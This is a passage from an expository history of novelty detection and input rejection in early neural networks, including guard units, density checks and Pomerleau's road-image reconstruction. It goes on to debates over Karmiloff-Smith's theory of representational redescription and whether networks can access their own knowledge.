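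The test can also accept an input that lacks most of the template's features, because it divides the number of shared features by the number in the input alone. A stray dot inside the template for an 8 has one feature, which the template shares, so the match is 1/1 and the dot passes at any vigilance. If the network learns at full speed, step 3 then reduces the template to that dot.

### Training on rubbish

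Networks trained by back-propagation had no templates to check, so the simplest way to make them refuse unfamiliar inputs was to train them on examples of what to refuse. Vasconcelos traces this "negative training" to Linden and Kindermann's 1989 paper on network inversion. For a digit reader, the trainer adds images that are not digits and either gives them their own output unit or sets the targets of all ten digit units low for those images. Bromley and Denker (1993) applied the method to such a reader in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

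Vasconcelos used a problem with two inputs to show why extra examples should help. Back-propagation places boundaries between the training classes, but nothing in training makes it place any around them, so each class's region stays open on its outer side. When he surrounded the classes with carefully chosen points to be refused, the network closed the regions. A ring of points is enough with two inputs, but his digit images had 384 black or white pixels, which allow about 4 × 10^115 different images. No one could surround the digits with examples in a space that large.

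He tested the method with networks of 80 hidden units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. He also trained one of the networks to reject random patterns of black and white pixels. He then gave both networks 2,000 new digits and 7,800 handwritten letters. A network rejected an image if its highest output did not exceed the others by a set margin.

| Required margin | Digits rejected, ordinary network | Digits rejected, noise-trained | Letters rejected, ordinary network | Letters rejected, noise-trained |
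|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.3% | 7.1% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 9.5% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 11.9% | 16.2% | 32% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 16.6% | 18.4% | 46% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 15.7% | 17.2% | 48% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 25.4% | 19.9% | 64% | 60% |

At most margins, the noise-trained network rejected about ten percentage points more of the letters than the ordinary network did. But it usually rejected more of the digits too, so some of this gain came from rejecting more inputs overall. It is fairer to compare the networks when they reject similar shares of the digits. At one such point, the ordinary network rejected 46% of the letters and 16.6% of the digits, while the noise-trained one rejected 48% and 16.2%, which is hardly an improvement. At other points in the table, the gain is up to about seven points.

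Vasconcelos attributed the uneven results to the choice of examples, since random dots are poor substitutes for letters. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar difficulty two decades later, when a digit-reading network retrained on one set of fooling images could still be fooled by the next. Negative training teaches a network to refuse particular kinds of invalid input, and engineers rarely know in advance which kinds will occur. It is more promising when the invalid inputs are predictable, as when a program that splits postcodes into digits keeps splitting them in the same wrong places.

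Letters are a severe test because some look like digits. At a margin of 0.25, the ordinary network read 288 of the 300 letter Os as zeros and 261 of the 300 Zs as twos, errors that no reader could avoid without context. But the five most common confusions of this kind account for only about a fifth of the letters the network accepted.

### Guard units

Vasconcelos thought that a practical method should rely only on the training classes and not on guesses about what might be outside them. His alternative was to add one "guard unit" for each digit. A guard unit's weights, w, are the average of all the training images of its digit, which takes a single pass through the data to compute. The ordinary network still picks the digit. The guard unit for that digit then compares the image x with its average and either lets the answer stand or vetoes it. In the simplest version it accepts the image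 if

x · w ≥ w · w − p

where x · w is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels, and p is an allowance for normal variation in handwriting.

The two parts complement each other. An average image works poorly for recognizing digits because it blurs together all the ways people write a 4, but it shows roughly where the 4s lie among all possible images. Vasconcelos inverted networks with guard units, searching for images they would accept as digits, and found that they were much less likely than ordinary networks to accept random-looking patterns.

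This formula also accepts some inputs it should refuse. If the whole page is black, every pixel of x is 1, and x · w is the sum of all the weights. The weights are averages between 0 and 1, so their sum is at least w · w, the sum of their squares. A solid black page therefore passes the guard unit for every digit. (The vigilance test has the opposite fault and passes a single dot.) Vasconcelos's second version of the guard unit avoids the black-page error by measuring the straight-line distance between x and w, which is large for such a page.

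Vasconcelos also cites Lee's comparison of three methods for reading handwritten characters. Two of them compare an input with stored points. Nearest-neighbour classification looks up the most similar training examples, and radial basis function networks have hidden units that respond to inputs near a stored centre. Both readily rejected random shapes, while the third method, a network trained by back-propagation, accepted them with high confidence. With enough training data, the three could classify characters about equally well. Because methods of similar accuracy differed so much in what they refused, this is good evidence that the ability to refuse such shapes is separate from the ability to classify characters.

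### Estimating how common an input is

A more general check is to estimate how often inputs like the current one occurred in training. Bishop (1994) proposed it for industry in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, because companies hesitated to rely on networks when nobody could show that their outputs would remain reliable in routine use. His test case was the monitoring of oil pipelines. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that offshore platforms can save money by sending oil, water and gas down one pipe instead of separating them at sea, but the operators then need to know how much of the flow is oil. A network can learn to estimate this from measurements taken outside the pipe, but it will still produce an estimate if the flow takes a form that was not in the training data.

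Bishop measured the novelty of an input by estimating the probability density of the training inputs, using a technique known as Parzen windows. The engineer keeps every training input and centres a small bell curve on each one. The density at a new input x is the average height of all n curves at that point:

p(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training input and K is the bell curve. The system does not rely on the network if the density, or its logarithm, falls below a threshold.

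A density check catches the ruled line at x = 5 that the unit took for a 7. Half the unit's training figures had no top bar (x = −1) and half had a normal one (x = 1). With bell curves of width 0.5, the density is about 0.40 at x = 1 and about 5 × 10^−15 at x = 5, so any sensible threshold rejects the ruled line. If the trainer adds a thousand figures with x = 5 to a set of 5,000, the density there rises to about 0.13. Those figures left the unit's weight unchanged, so only the density records that they were in the training set.

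A network can detect unfamiliar images by storing known inputs and comparing each new image with all of them. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, reduced the storage and comparison needed by summarising the data with a limited number of bell curves. Their system added curves as it learned normal states, then used the threshold from training to decide which new data were novel. They applied it to medical recordings to detect epileptic seizures as novel events.

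The width of the curves also matters. With a width of 3 instead of 0.5, the density is 0.12 at x = 1 and 0.036 at x = 5, so the ruled line looks only about three times rarer than a normal bar. If the curves are too narrow, every new piece of handwriting looks unfamiliar.

Density is relevant to reliability because training hardly constrains a network's answers in regions where examples are rare. An answer there is unsupported, though it may still be right. Bishop then examined how the novelty of pipeline data was related to the reliability of the network's outputs.

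### Redrawing the road

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) described a way to check whether an input was familiar without storing the training inputs. His network steered a test vehicle, the Navlab, using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. It learned from about three minutes of a person's driving over a quarter to half a mile of road. Its hidden units, far fewer than the 960 pixels, came to represent features that mattered for steering, such as the position of the road's edges.

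Pomerleau added 960 further output units and trained the network to reproduce the camera image on them while it also learned to steer. Everything in the redrawn image has to pass through the few hidden units. They can encode the kinds of road on which they were trained, but a fork or an extra lane does not fit their scheme and comes out wrong. The system measures the match by the correlation between the actual image I and the reconstruction R:

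ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

The first term is the average pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's pixels. Pomerleau chose correlation because it isn't affected by overall differences in brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

He tested this on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network had learned only the path. He recorded its reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, and its steering error, the difference between its steering and a person's. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92, which is high, but it comes from one drive in which the road changed partway. Both errors rose when the second lane appeared, which alone would produce a high correlation even if reconstruction error poorly predicted small steering errors on the path.

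The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. This was a graded form of refusal, suited to a task in which the system cannot simply stop steering. If a map showed an intersection ahead, the system used a sharp rise in reconstruction error to detect that it had arrived. The system also ran several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and followed whichever reconstructed the image best. This allowed the Navlab to drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Earlier methods for combining networks judged which one was most suitable, but Pomerleau pointed out that his measure could also show when none of them was suitable.

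The method depends on the network's limitations. With many hidden units or very varied training, a network could learn to copy almost any image, and good copies would no longer indicate familiarity. The hidden units also have to represent details irrelevant to steering. Pomerleau had not seen this cause harm, and he suggested giving the reconstruction its own hidden units if it did. But a good copy from separate units would show only that the picture resembled those they were trained on, and he did not know whether it would predict steering errors as well. He had not tried the method outside driving. Vasconcelos mentions a 1995 system by Japkowicz and colleagues that detected novelty by reconstruction in other practical tasks, though it still needed examples of the inputs to reject.

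### A familiarity monitor in a model of memory

Psychologists were meanwhile using a similar check to explain human memory. Metcalfe proposed one in 1993 for CHARM, the composite holographic associative recall model. CHARM represents each event as a list of numbers, combines the lists of associated events, and adds every result to a single memory trace. Because the model only adds to the trace, an event stored a hundred times at full strength would be a hundred times as strong as one stored once, and would obscure the weaker event at recall.

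Metcalfe's solution was a monitor that compares each incoming event with the trace before the model stores it. The more familiar the event, the more weakly the model stores it. In a simplified example, if each repetition adds half the strength that is still missing, the event's strength goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never exceeds 1. Without this monitoring and control, the memory would stop working.

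Metcalfe proposed that people's feeling of knowing draws on the same signal. If so, the feeling reflects how familiar the question is and is available before they start searching for the answer. This would help explain how people can say "I don't know" faster than they could complete a search.

She also used the model to explain Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that usually results from a lack of vitamin B1 in people with long-term alcoholism. Shimamura and Squire had found in 1986 that Korsakoff patients' feelings of knowing were inaccurate, while those of some other amnesic patients were about as accurate as healthy people's. Korsakoff patients also perform differently when they have to remember several short lists in a row. If every list consists of animals, most people do worse with each one but recover when the lists switch to another category, such as fruit. Korsakoff patients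 tend not to recover. In CHARM, the monitor detects that the fruit is novel, and the model stores it strongly. Disabling the monitor removes this advantage for the new category, along with the basis for the model's feelings of knowing.

The simulation shows that losing such a monitor would be enough to cause both symptoms, even though they seem unrelated. It does not show that this is what happens in Korsakoff's syndrome, which often involves damage to several parts of the brain, so separate injuries could produce the same combination.

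### When density misleads

Bishop's problem is now usually called out-of-distribution detection. Later research found a fault in his rule, which is that familiar inputs need not have high density when each input consists of very many numbers. The fault is hard to see when each input is only one or two numbers. Choi and colleagues pointed it out in 2018, and *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) cites their work after crediting Bishop with first suggesting the method.

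If an input consists of 256 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r² is the sum of the squares of the numbers. The density is highest when all the numbers are 0. Each square averages 1, so r² averages 256 and is nearly always between about 190 and 320. The all-zero input therefore has a density about e^128, or 4 × 10^55, times that of a typical training example, although nothing like it would occur in training. A rule that refuses only low-density inputs would accept it and rate it the most familiar input possible.

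This also happens with real images. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of density model on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They found that the models gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs.

*Density of States Estimation* keeps the density model but flags any input whose score is unusually high or unusually low compared with the scores of the training examples. In the example, an r² of 0 is as suspicious as an r² of 600. To judge which scores are common, it can use the bell-curve technique that Bishop applied to the inputs, but on only a few numbers per image.

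Another approach uses the ratio of two probability densities. Meinke and Hein fitted one density model to familiar data and another to a chosen collection of unfamiliar data, and lowered the network's confidence on inputs that the second model fitted relatively well. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) defends such ratios as a principled method and not just a patch. Using them raises the same difficulty as using rubbish data, because someone has to choose what the unfamiliar data should look like.

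Researchers have also returned to uncertainty about the weights. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), which cites Bishop's paper, pursues the idea behind MacKay's moderated outputs when examples are scarce. The idea has the best chance of working there, since moderation did little about the ruled line once training figures were plentiful. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe argued in 2021 that, in common types of network, even a proper calculation over all plausible weights does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs.

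### Unfamiliar does not mean unknown

All these checks assume that a network is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and reliable on familiar ones, but either part of that assumption can be wrong. A person who has learned to add can work out 4,817 + 2,236 without having seen that sum before. The same person may wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital despite having heard about the country a hundred times.

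A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. A strict familiarity check would have rejected oddly drawn digits that the postcode reader read correctly. Vasconcelos's ordinary network misread 8% of the test digits when it had to answer every time. These were all handwritten digits of the kind it had learned, so even a perfect novelty filter, one that admitted every digit and stopped every letter, would have prevented none of those errors.

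It is hard to decide which inputs count as similar. Suppose a 1 is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 12 pixels high. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right changes 48 pixels, because 24 lose their ink and 24 others gain it. Adding a 10-pixel bar at the top, which turns the 1 into a 7, changes only 10. A filter that compares images pixel by pixel will therefore rate the shifted 1 as much less similar to the original than the 7 is, while a good digit reader has learned to ignore the shift and respond to the bar.

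An engineer could instead measure similarity in the network's hidden layer, where a harmless shift of the image may make little difference. But the hidden units were trained to distinguish one digit from another, not necessarily a digit from a paw print. A hidden-layer filter may therefore accept too much, whereas a pixel filter is likely to refuse too much. Pomerleau's design is a compromise because its hidden units must keep enough information to reconstruct the image.

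People also confuse familiarity with knowledge. In 1992 Reder and Ritter had participants practise arithmetic problems and decide very quickly whether they could retrieve each answer from memory or would have to calculate it. Some later problems combined familiar numbers with a different operation, so the participants had never learned the answers. The more often they had seen the numbers, the more likely they were to choose retrieval. This fits Metcalfe's proposal that the feeling of knowing begins with the familiarity of the question, and it shows that a feeling produced this way can be wrong about what a person knows.

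Guérin and colleagues argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that a safety monitor should be judged by how many of a network's wrong answers it stops rather than by how many unfamiliar inputs it spots. In their experiments, monitors that were very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the best at spotting them was not necessarily the best at catching errors.

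A density check for unfamiliar inputs is still worth adding to a confidence threshold, because the two catch different problems. The density check stops an unknown letter that the network scores 0.98 as a 4, and the threshold stops a digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9. Neither stops a familiar kind of digit that the network misreads with high confidence. Catching those errors requires evidence of where the network has gone wrong before. Some researchers used such evidence to train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes.

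## What did "knowledge in the system, but not to the system" mean?

A guard unit or a density check can stop a digit reader from giving an answer, but neither uses what the reader has learned. Each compares the image with something else that the engineer retained from training. Some psychologists and philosophers of the period asked why a network could not draw on its own knowledge instead. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) gave the best-known answer in *The Cognizer's Innards*, where they wrote that what a trained network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system".

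Suppose the digit reader has learned that closed loops matter for recognising an 8. This knowledge affects its ten outputs whenever it receives an image, but no other process can use it. The reader can't use it to draw an 8, to compare an 8 with a B, or to warn anyone that the 8s in a new typeface have open loops. Clark, a philosopher of mind, and Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, attributed this to the way a network combines everything it learns about a subject into a single structure. They saw benefits in this arrangement, but it makes working with one aspect of the knowledge separately from the rest practically impossible.

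The philosopher Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, compared such knowledge to the behaviour of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. A biologist can explain why this helps the cuckoo survive. The cuckoo acts as if it knew the explanation, without having any idea of it.

### Redescription after mastery

Karmiloff-Smith believed that children begin with knowledge like a network's and then go beyond it. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith (1994) used the term "representational redescription" for the process by which information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. One of her examples, which Brook (1998) retells in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, is learning a piece of music. At first, a learner puts the notes and phrases together until she can play the piece through.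 She can play the whole piece louder or softer, but can change little else. Later she can start in the middle, stress particular notes and improvise. According to Karmiloff-Smith, she has by then made a second description of the piece, whose parts she can handle separately.

Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, distinguished four levels of knowledge.

| Level | Form of the knowledge | What it makes possible |
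|---|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | A procedure that runs only as a whole | Performing the skill |
| Primary explicit (E-i) | A redescription in the same code, such as a spatial or linguistic one | Unconscious comparison of its parts with those of other procedures |
| Secondary explicit (E-ii) | A further redescription in the same code | Conscious access, not necessarily in words |
| Tertiary explicit (E-iii) | A redescription in an abstract code | Links to the same knowledge in other codes, and often a verbal report |

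Each redescription loses some detail but makes the knowledge easier to access. Karmiloff-Smith compared this to a program by Evans that solved analogy puzzles about pictures. The program could describe a picture as points, lines or shapes, and the description in shapes no longer contained the points. The child keeps the original procedure and can still use it. This would explain how an adult can speak fluently without thinking about grammar and also answer a question about grammar.

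Karmiloff-Smith divided the process into three phases. In phase 1, children try to match what adults do, correcting their mistakes until they succeed consistently. In phase 2, they turn their attention to their own representations and link those they had stored separately. Their performance may get worse for a while. In phase 3, they take account of the outside world again, and their performance looks as it did at the end of phase 1, though it now draws on linked representations. A child can be in phase 1 for one part of language and phase 3 for another, so the phases do not correspond to ages.

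Karmiloff-Smith's most distinctive claim is that repeated success starts phase 2. She proposed that success makes a procedure stable, and that this stability is the cue for redescription. Failure still helps children build the procedure. Marshall and Morton had proposed in 1978 that children become aware of language through a mechanism that detects errors. Karmiloff-Smith objected that, if this were the only route, a child who learned some part of a language without errors could never become aware of it.

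Back-propagation works in the opposite way. Its error signals shrink towards zero as the outputs approach their targets, so a network changes less as it improves, and once it has mastered its training set, almost nothing drives it to reorganise.

### An extra word and a house with wings

French articles provided some of the evidence. *Un mouchoir* can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", and children learn to use it correctly in both senses. Some later start saying *un de mouchoir* when they mean exactly one, and keep *un mouchoir* for the other sense. As McClelland (2021) explains in *Representational Redescription*, Karmiloff-Smith took such errors as a sign that children were comparing procedures they had previously kept separate. Children later drop the extra word and sound like adults again.

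She suggested that the extra word helps children manage the new distinction, much as counting on their fingers helps them add. She also noticed that children sometimes corrected sentences that were already grammatical and clear. Neither behaviour makes sense as a response to failure, because listeners had understood the children.

The errors are weaker evidence that children had redescribed anything. Adults say *un de ces mouchoirs*, "one of these handkerchiefs", so a child could be extending a familiar pattern too far. Ordinary networks can also get worse temporarily before they improve, as Plunkett and Marchman simulated in 1991 with a network that learned English past tenses. Because children say the same things in phases 1 and 3, the theory depends heavily on how one interprets their mistakes in phase 2.

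Karmiloff-Smith discusses a study by Böhme that gives some direct evidence that skill and awareness do not always go together. Böhme tested how well German-speaking children used possessives and grammatical gender, and how well they could detect, correct and explain errors in them. Children who showed high awareness on the first test tended to perform well five months later, but high performance on the first test did not predict high awareness on the second. This does not fit well with the idea that mastery leads to awareness, although five months may have been too short for awareness to develop, and good performance is not necessarily the stable mastery the theory requires.

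Karmiloff-Smith (1990), in *Constraints on representational change*, used drawing to test flexibility more directly. She asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then "a house that does not exist", and to do the same for a man and an animal. To follow the instructions, the children had to change a drawing they could already do well.

Picard and Vinter (2007) report in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior* that the children aged 4 to 6 in this experiment mainly left parts out or changed their size and shape. Those aged 8 to 10 also moved parts around and borrowed parts from other kinds of things, drawing, for example, a house with wings or a man with a horse's legs. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the younger children's procedures were isolated from one another and ran in a fixed order. At first she also thought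 children could not interrupt these procedures once they had started one.

Later experiments disproved the claim about interruption. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, asked children to draw a man with a beard, a strange man, and a normal man that they had to stop drawing partway through. Young children could change a drawing in the middle, and the order in which they drew the parts was less rigid than Karmiloff-Smith had predicted. By then she had revised her view and proposed that children combine several smaller routines.

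The wording of the instructions also mattered. Young children could combine categories when asked for something specific, but rarely did so when asked for something that does not exist. Some of the difference between age groups in the original experiment may therefore reflect how children understood the request.

Interrupting a routine early still seems difficult. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Constraints on Representational Change*, asked preschool children to draw a man with two heads. Picard and Vinter report that the children who failed tended to draw two complete men, as if they had to finish the routine. Those who succeeded tended to insert the second head early. Most children kept their usual order whether they succeeded or failed, so a fixed order did not cause the failures.

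Picard and Vinter then tested 240 children aged 5 to 9 on combinations that included a house with wings and a house shaped like a boot. Some children drew from imagination, and others copied clay models, photographs or line drawings. As the children got better at combining categories, their procedures became less rigid because they could interrupt a routine early, not because they could rearrange its parts. This supports the general idea that early skills are hard to take apart, but not Karmiloff-Smith's original description of them as fixed sequences.

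None of these tasks required children to judge their own accuracy. A child who draws a house with wings shows that she can combine what she knows about houses and birds, but not that she can tell which of her drawings other people won't recognise.

### The balance scale

McClelland, a leading connectionist, presented a network at a conference in Oxford in 1987 that seemed to develop in much the same way as children. It predicted which side of a balance scale would go down. In one such problem, there might be three weights on the second peg to the left of the centre and two weights on the fourth peg to the right. The turning force on each side is the number of weights times their distance from the centre:

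left: 3 × 2 = 6  right: 2 × 4 = 8

The right side goes down. Siegler had found in 1976 that children at first choose the side with more weights, which in this case is the wrong one. Later they also take distance into account.

McClelland's network had separate input units for weight and distance, two hidden units for each, and an output unit for each side of the scale. He trained it by back-propagation and included extra problems in which only the weights differed, because he assumed that children have more experience with weight than with distance. The network went through a similar progression. It first responded to weight, and training later strengthened the connections that carried information about distance.

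Karmiloff-Smith, who was in the audience, told McClelland afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but had left out redescription, which mattered more to her. She and Clark later made this criticism in a paper that discussed his network. They argued that networks account rather well for how children first learn a skill, but that a network's learning ends with the implicit representations from which a child's redescription starts.

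A child who realises that distance matters can use the idea for other tasks. She can move closer to the centre of a see-saw when her younger brother gets on, or work out which peg would make the two sides of the scale balance. The trained network can only turn weights and distances into a prediction about which side will go down. An experimenter could find a balancing position by trying different inputs or running the network backwards, but they would have to organise the search themselves.

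### Recurrent networks and a pruned copy

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith looked for a network design that did more. One candidate was the recurrent network, which receives a sequence one element at a time and uses an extra layer to keep information about earlier ones. Elman had trained such networks to predict the next word in simple sentences. When he analysed their hidden activities with a clustering program, the words fell into groups that corresponded to nouns and verbs.

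These groups look like the explicit categories that redescription is supposed to produce, but Elman, not the network, found them. The network had no process that could pick out the group of nouns and use it for something other than predicting the next word. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, reports that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith judged recurrent networks to be at level I. A recurrent network's memory mixes the earlier elements of a sequence, just as its weights mix what it has learned.

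Their own suggestion began with skeletonisation, a method that Mozer and Smolensky published in 1989 for removing the least useful units from a trained network. The relevance of a unit is the increase in error that removing it would cause:

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

Suppose the digit reader's average error is 0.020, and removing one hidden unit would raise it to 0.021, while removing another would raise it to 0.150. A unit's relevance is that increase, so the first has a relevance of 0.001 and the second 0.130. The trainer removes the first unit and may then retrain the rest. Each hidden unit accounts for 267 of the digit reader's 8,020 adjustable numbers, so reducing the hidden units from 30 to 10 would leave 2,680.

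Pruning makes a network simpler but may leave it less well adapted to its training examples. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith therefore proposed pruning a copy and keeping the original. The system could go on using the original for its usual task, and use the copy to form broader generalisations or as a starting point for learning something related. This resembles redescription in that it begins only when the network has mastered its task, gives up detail for simplicity, and preserves the original skill.

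Abrahamsen considered this the paper's most original and potentially important suggestion, but she doubted that pruning would be enough. If a network has merged the steps of a procedure, removing units doesn't obviously separate them again. The pruned digit reader would still have no separate entry for an 8, and it would still need another process that could use it for something besides reading digits.

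She had considered copying networks herself and had trouble finding a case where it would help. A child who understands that squashing a ball of clay does not change the amount of clay may later realise that it does not change the weight either. Copying the whole network seems promising here, but the inputs for the two problems would differ, and the system would need to work out on its own what each input unit in the copy should represent.

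Children seem to copy something much smaller than a whole network. In a study by Landau and Abrahamsen, six-year-olds used dolls to show what they thought family words meant. For "mother", most of them picked a child and a woman. For "grandmother", many picked a child and a grey-haired woman, leaving out the parent in between. They seemed to have copied their idea of a mother and made her older. In a network, that idea would correspond to the activity that a single word produces. An ordinary network already does something similar without copying anything, because a new input produces activity like that of the familiar inputs it most resembles.

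### Dennett on talking to oneself

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people's ability to use language comes from a deeper ability to redescribe what they know. They suggested that some other mammals might share this ability, but that hamsters, sea slugs and standard networks lack it. Dennett suspected that they had this at least partly backwards, and suggested that children learn to redescribe their knowledge by learning to talk.

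Dennett gave the example of a mother who warns her child, "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child may not understand the words, but she comes to associate their sounds with approaching the stove. She starts saying them herself, sometimes in the right place and sometimes at random. Dennett called this habit "semi-understood self-commentary". It gives the child something she can remember and think about later. Eventually she can drop the sounds and use silent labels, which Dennett identified with concepts.

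In his account, children don't have to understand the labels at first. This matters because understanding them would require the ability he was trying to explain. He compared the labels to high-speed photographs. A camera can record an event without understanding it, and scientists can study the picture at leisure.

A label also has to be easy to recognise as a label. Someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key could put a tick on each box she has checked. A small dent would be a poor label, because some boxes may already have dents. Dennett thought that words make good mental labels because they are distinctive and largely arbitrary.

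This is relevant to metaknowledge because Dennett denied that animals without language can examine their own concepts. A dog can recognise cats, but on his view it can't ask itself whether it knows what cats are. A polar bear deals expertly with snow but can't consider snow in general. He admitted that he was putting the idea in an extreme form and that the truth was probably more complicated. He also warned against exaggerating how fixed a trained skill is, since a pianist will probably find organ pedals easier than someone who has never played.

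The experiments on monkeys that declined memory tests limit what Dennett's view can explain, because monkeys have no natural language. Dennett could reply, like Carruthers, that responding to a weak memory is not the same as thinking about it. If so, language may be necessary for reflecting on one's knowledge but not for a useful confidence signal. Karmiloff-Smith held that children redescribe their knowledge for internal reasons and that being able to tell others about it is a by-product. It is hard to separate these views by studying children, because they improve at both talking and redescription over the same years. Networks trained on language later offered another way to test Dennett's proposal.

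### New processes instead of new representations

Abrahamsen questioned whether children need to redescribe their knowledge at all. She illustrated her alternative with an imaginary girl, Paloma, who already has separate concepts of a head, arms and legs when she learns to draw people. Paloma uses these concepts to build her drawing routine. With practice, the steps become attached to one another and lose their connection to the concepts, so she can run the routine only as a whole.

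Later, someone asks Paloma to draw a man that does not exist, and she leaves out a leg. In Abrahamsen's account, she has acquired one process that selects the concept of a leg as relevant and another that uses it to find the corresponding part of her drawing routine. She later develops a process that rearranges concepts, which lets her swap an arm and a leg. She has learned to apply concepts she already had to her existing routine, without making a new description of it.

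This account is appealing partly because it needs fewer representations. It could also help explain the ages at which the changes occur. Karmiloff-Smith maintained that redescription happens separately in each area of knowledge, but Abrahamsen noticed that several areas reached the same levels at about the same ages: implicit knowledge at 3 to 4, the first explicit level at 5, and the higher levels at 6 to 7. This would make sense if children acquire general processes that apply in more than one area. Abrahamsen did not claim to have settled the question, since existing data were compatible with both accounts.

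Both accounts imply that a network is missing something. Unlike Paloma, whose concept of a leg exists apart from her drawing routine, the digit reader has no concept of a loop apart from its weights for recognising digits. A new process would therefore have nothing to match against those weights. The designer would have to supply such concepts, or give the network other tasks from which it could learn them. Abrahamsen also suggested building procedures out of several connected networks, each performing one step. This would keep the steps separate from the start.

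### Attempts to build redescription

Brook tested some of these ideas with cascade-correlation, a training method that Fahlman and Lebiere had introduced in 1990. The network starts without hidden units. When training stops reducing its error, the program adds a hidden unit whose activity closely follows the remaining errors. It then freezes the unit's incoming weights and trains the output connections again. Each later unit receives the original inputs and the activities of all the earlier hidden units, so the network builds new features on top of old ones while keeping the old ones.

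Brook thought this growing hierarchy resembled redescription. Her first main model used cascade-correlation to learn about French articles. She found that the network changed how it represented the articles' functions and made mistakes that she compared to children's. Her second model used a recurrent version of cascade-correlation to learn to count and to compare small quantities. Some of what it learned transferred from one task to another, as would be expected if the knowledge had become more accessible.

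Brook also trained networks on artificial grammars with the same structure and tested whether learning one helped with another. The results suggested that transfer depended mainly on whether the inputs looked alike, as it does with other networks that learn from labelled examples, and less on any grasp of the shared structure. This made the earlier transfer less impressive, because someone who understands a pattern should be able to recognise it in different symbols.

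Cascade-correlation also adds a unit because the network has stopped improving but still makes errors, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's children redescribe a skill because they have mastered it. The method therefore shows how a network can build new representations while preserving old ones, but not why it would do so once it had succeeded.

In 2021, McClelland agreed with the main criticism, writing that standard networks do not seem to represent or manipulate their own knowledge explicitly. He pointed to work by Cleeremans and colleagues on how explicit knowledge could arise from such networks, and described an approach he had developed with Lampinen and published in 2020.

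In Lampinen's system, one network plays a game, and a second network uses a pattern of activity representing the task to set all of the first network's connection weights. The pattern works as a description of a strategy, and a third network can learn to change it. Lampinen trained the system to convert patterns for winning certain games into patterns for losing them, and it could then make the same change for other games. He also produced patterns from descriptions in ordinary language.

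This comes much closer to Karmiloff-Smith's idea, because another process can use knowledge that would otherwise remain in the weights. The system can apply "do the opposite" to a game without learning from scratch how to lose it. But Lampinen decided which changes the system should learn. McClelland acknowledged that children seem to start the process themselves and that existing designs had not captured this.

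A description of a strategy also need not include an estimate of how good the strategy is. The system could represent a poor strategy for one game as completely as an excellent strategy for another, and convert both into strategies for losing. It would need additional information about how its strategies had performed to distinguish the good ones from the bad.

### Having a rule and knowing where it fails

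Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, make a finer distinction that helps to explain this gap. Knowledge involves a person, a fact, and the person's attitude to the fact, and someone may represent some of these parts explicitly but not others. If the word "butter" flashes on a screen, it might activate the idea of butter in a viewer's mind without her connecting the idea to the screen. She might also represent that the word on the screen means "butter". Or she might represent that she sees that the word means "butter", which includes herself and how she got the information. Dienes and Perner argue that only this last, fullest representation makes the knowledge conscious.

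Redescription mainly concerns the fact a child has learned. A child who works out that distance matters on a balance scale can use that fact in new ways, but she may not have represented whether she knows it, suspects it or is guessing. Karmiloff-Smith's first explicit level is unconscious, so a child can reach it without thinking about her own knowledge. The higher levels involve conscious access and, if Dienes and Perner are right, would require the child to represent herself as knowing.

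A person with explicit knowledge can still be wrong about what she knows. A girl might have clearly formulated the rule that the side of a see-saw with more weights goes down. She can explain it to a friend, apply it and say, "I know this is how it works." The rule works when the distances are equal but fails when the side with fewer weights goes down because they are further out. Her knowledge is explicit in every sense that Dienes and Perner distinguish, but she does not know where her rule fails. TEIRESIAS was similarly limited because it could inspect its rules but could not determine whether they were true.

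Redescription also can't recover information that learning did not keep. The unit that distinguished 7s from 1s ended up with the same weight whether or not its training examples included figures with very long bars, so even a perfect redescription of that weight could not show whether they did. The detail lost in redescription makes this worse, because if a child's redescription of a skill leaves out the cases she learned it from, the new version may seem more general than her experience justifies.

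A useful "I don't know" doesn't require redescription either. The postcode reader never redescribed what it had learned, yet engineers could use its outputs to reject a large share of its errors. People can have a feeling of knowing without being able to produce the answer, which is nearly the reverse of the girl's problem. In these cases, only a signal about the knowledge has to be accessible, not the knowledge itself.

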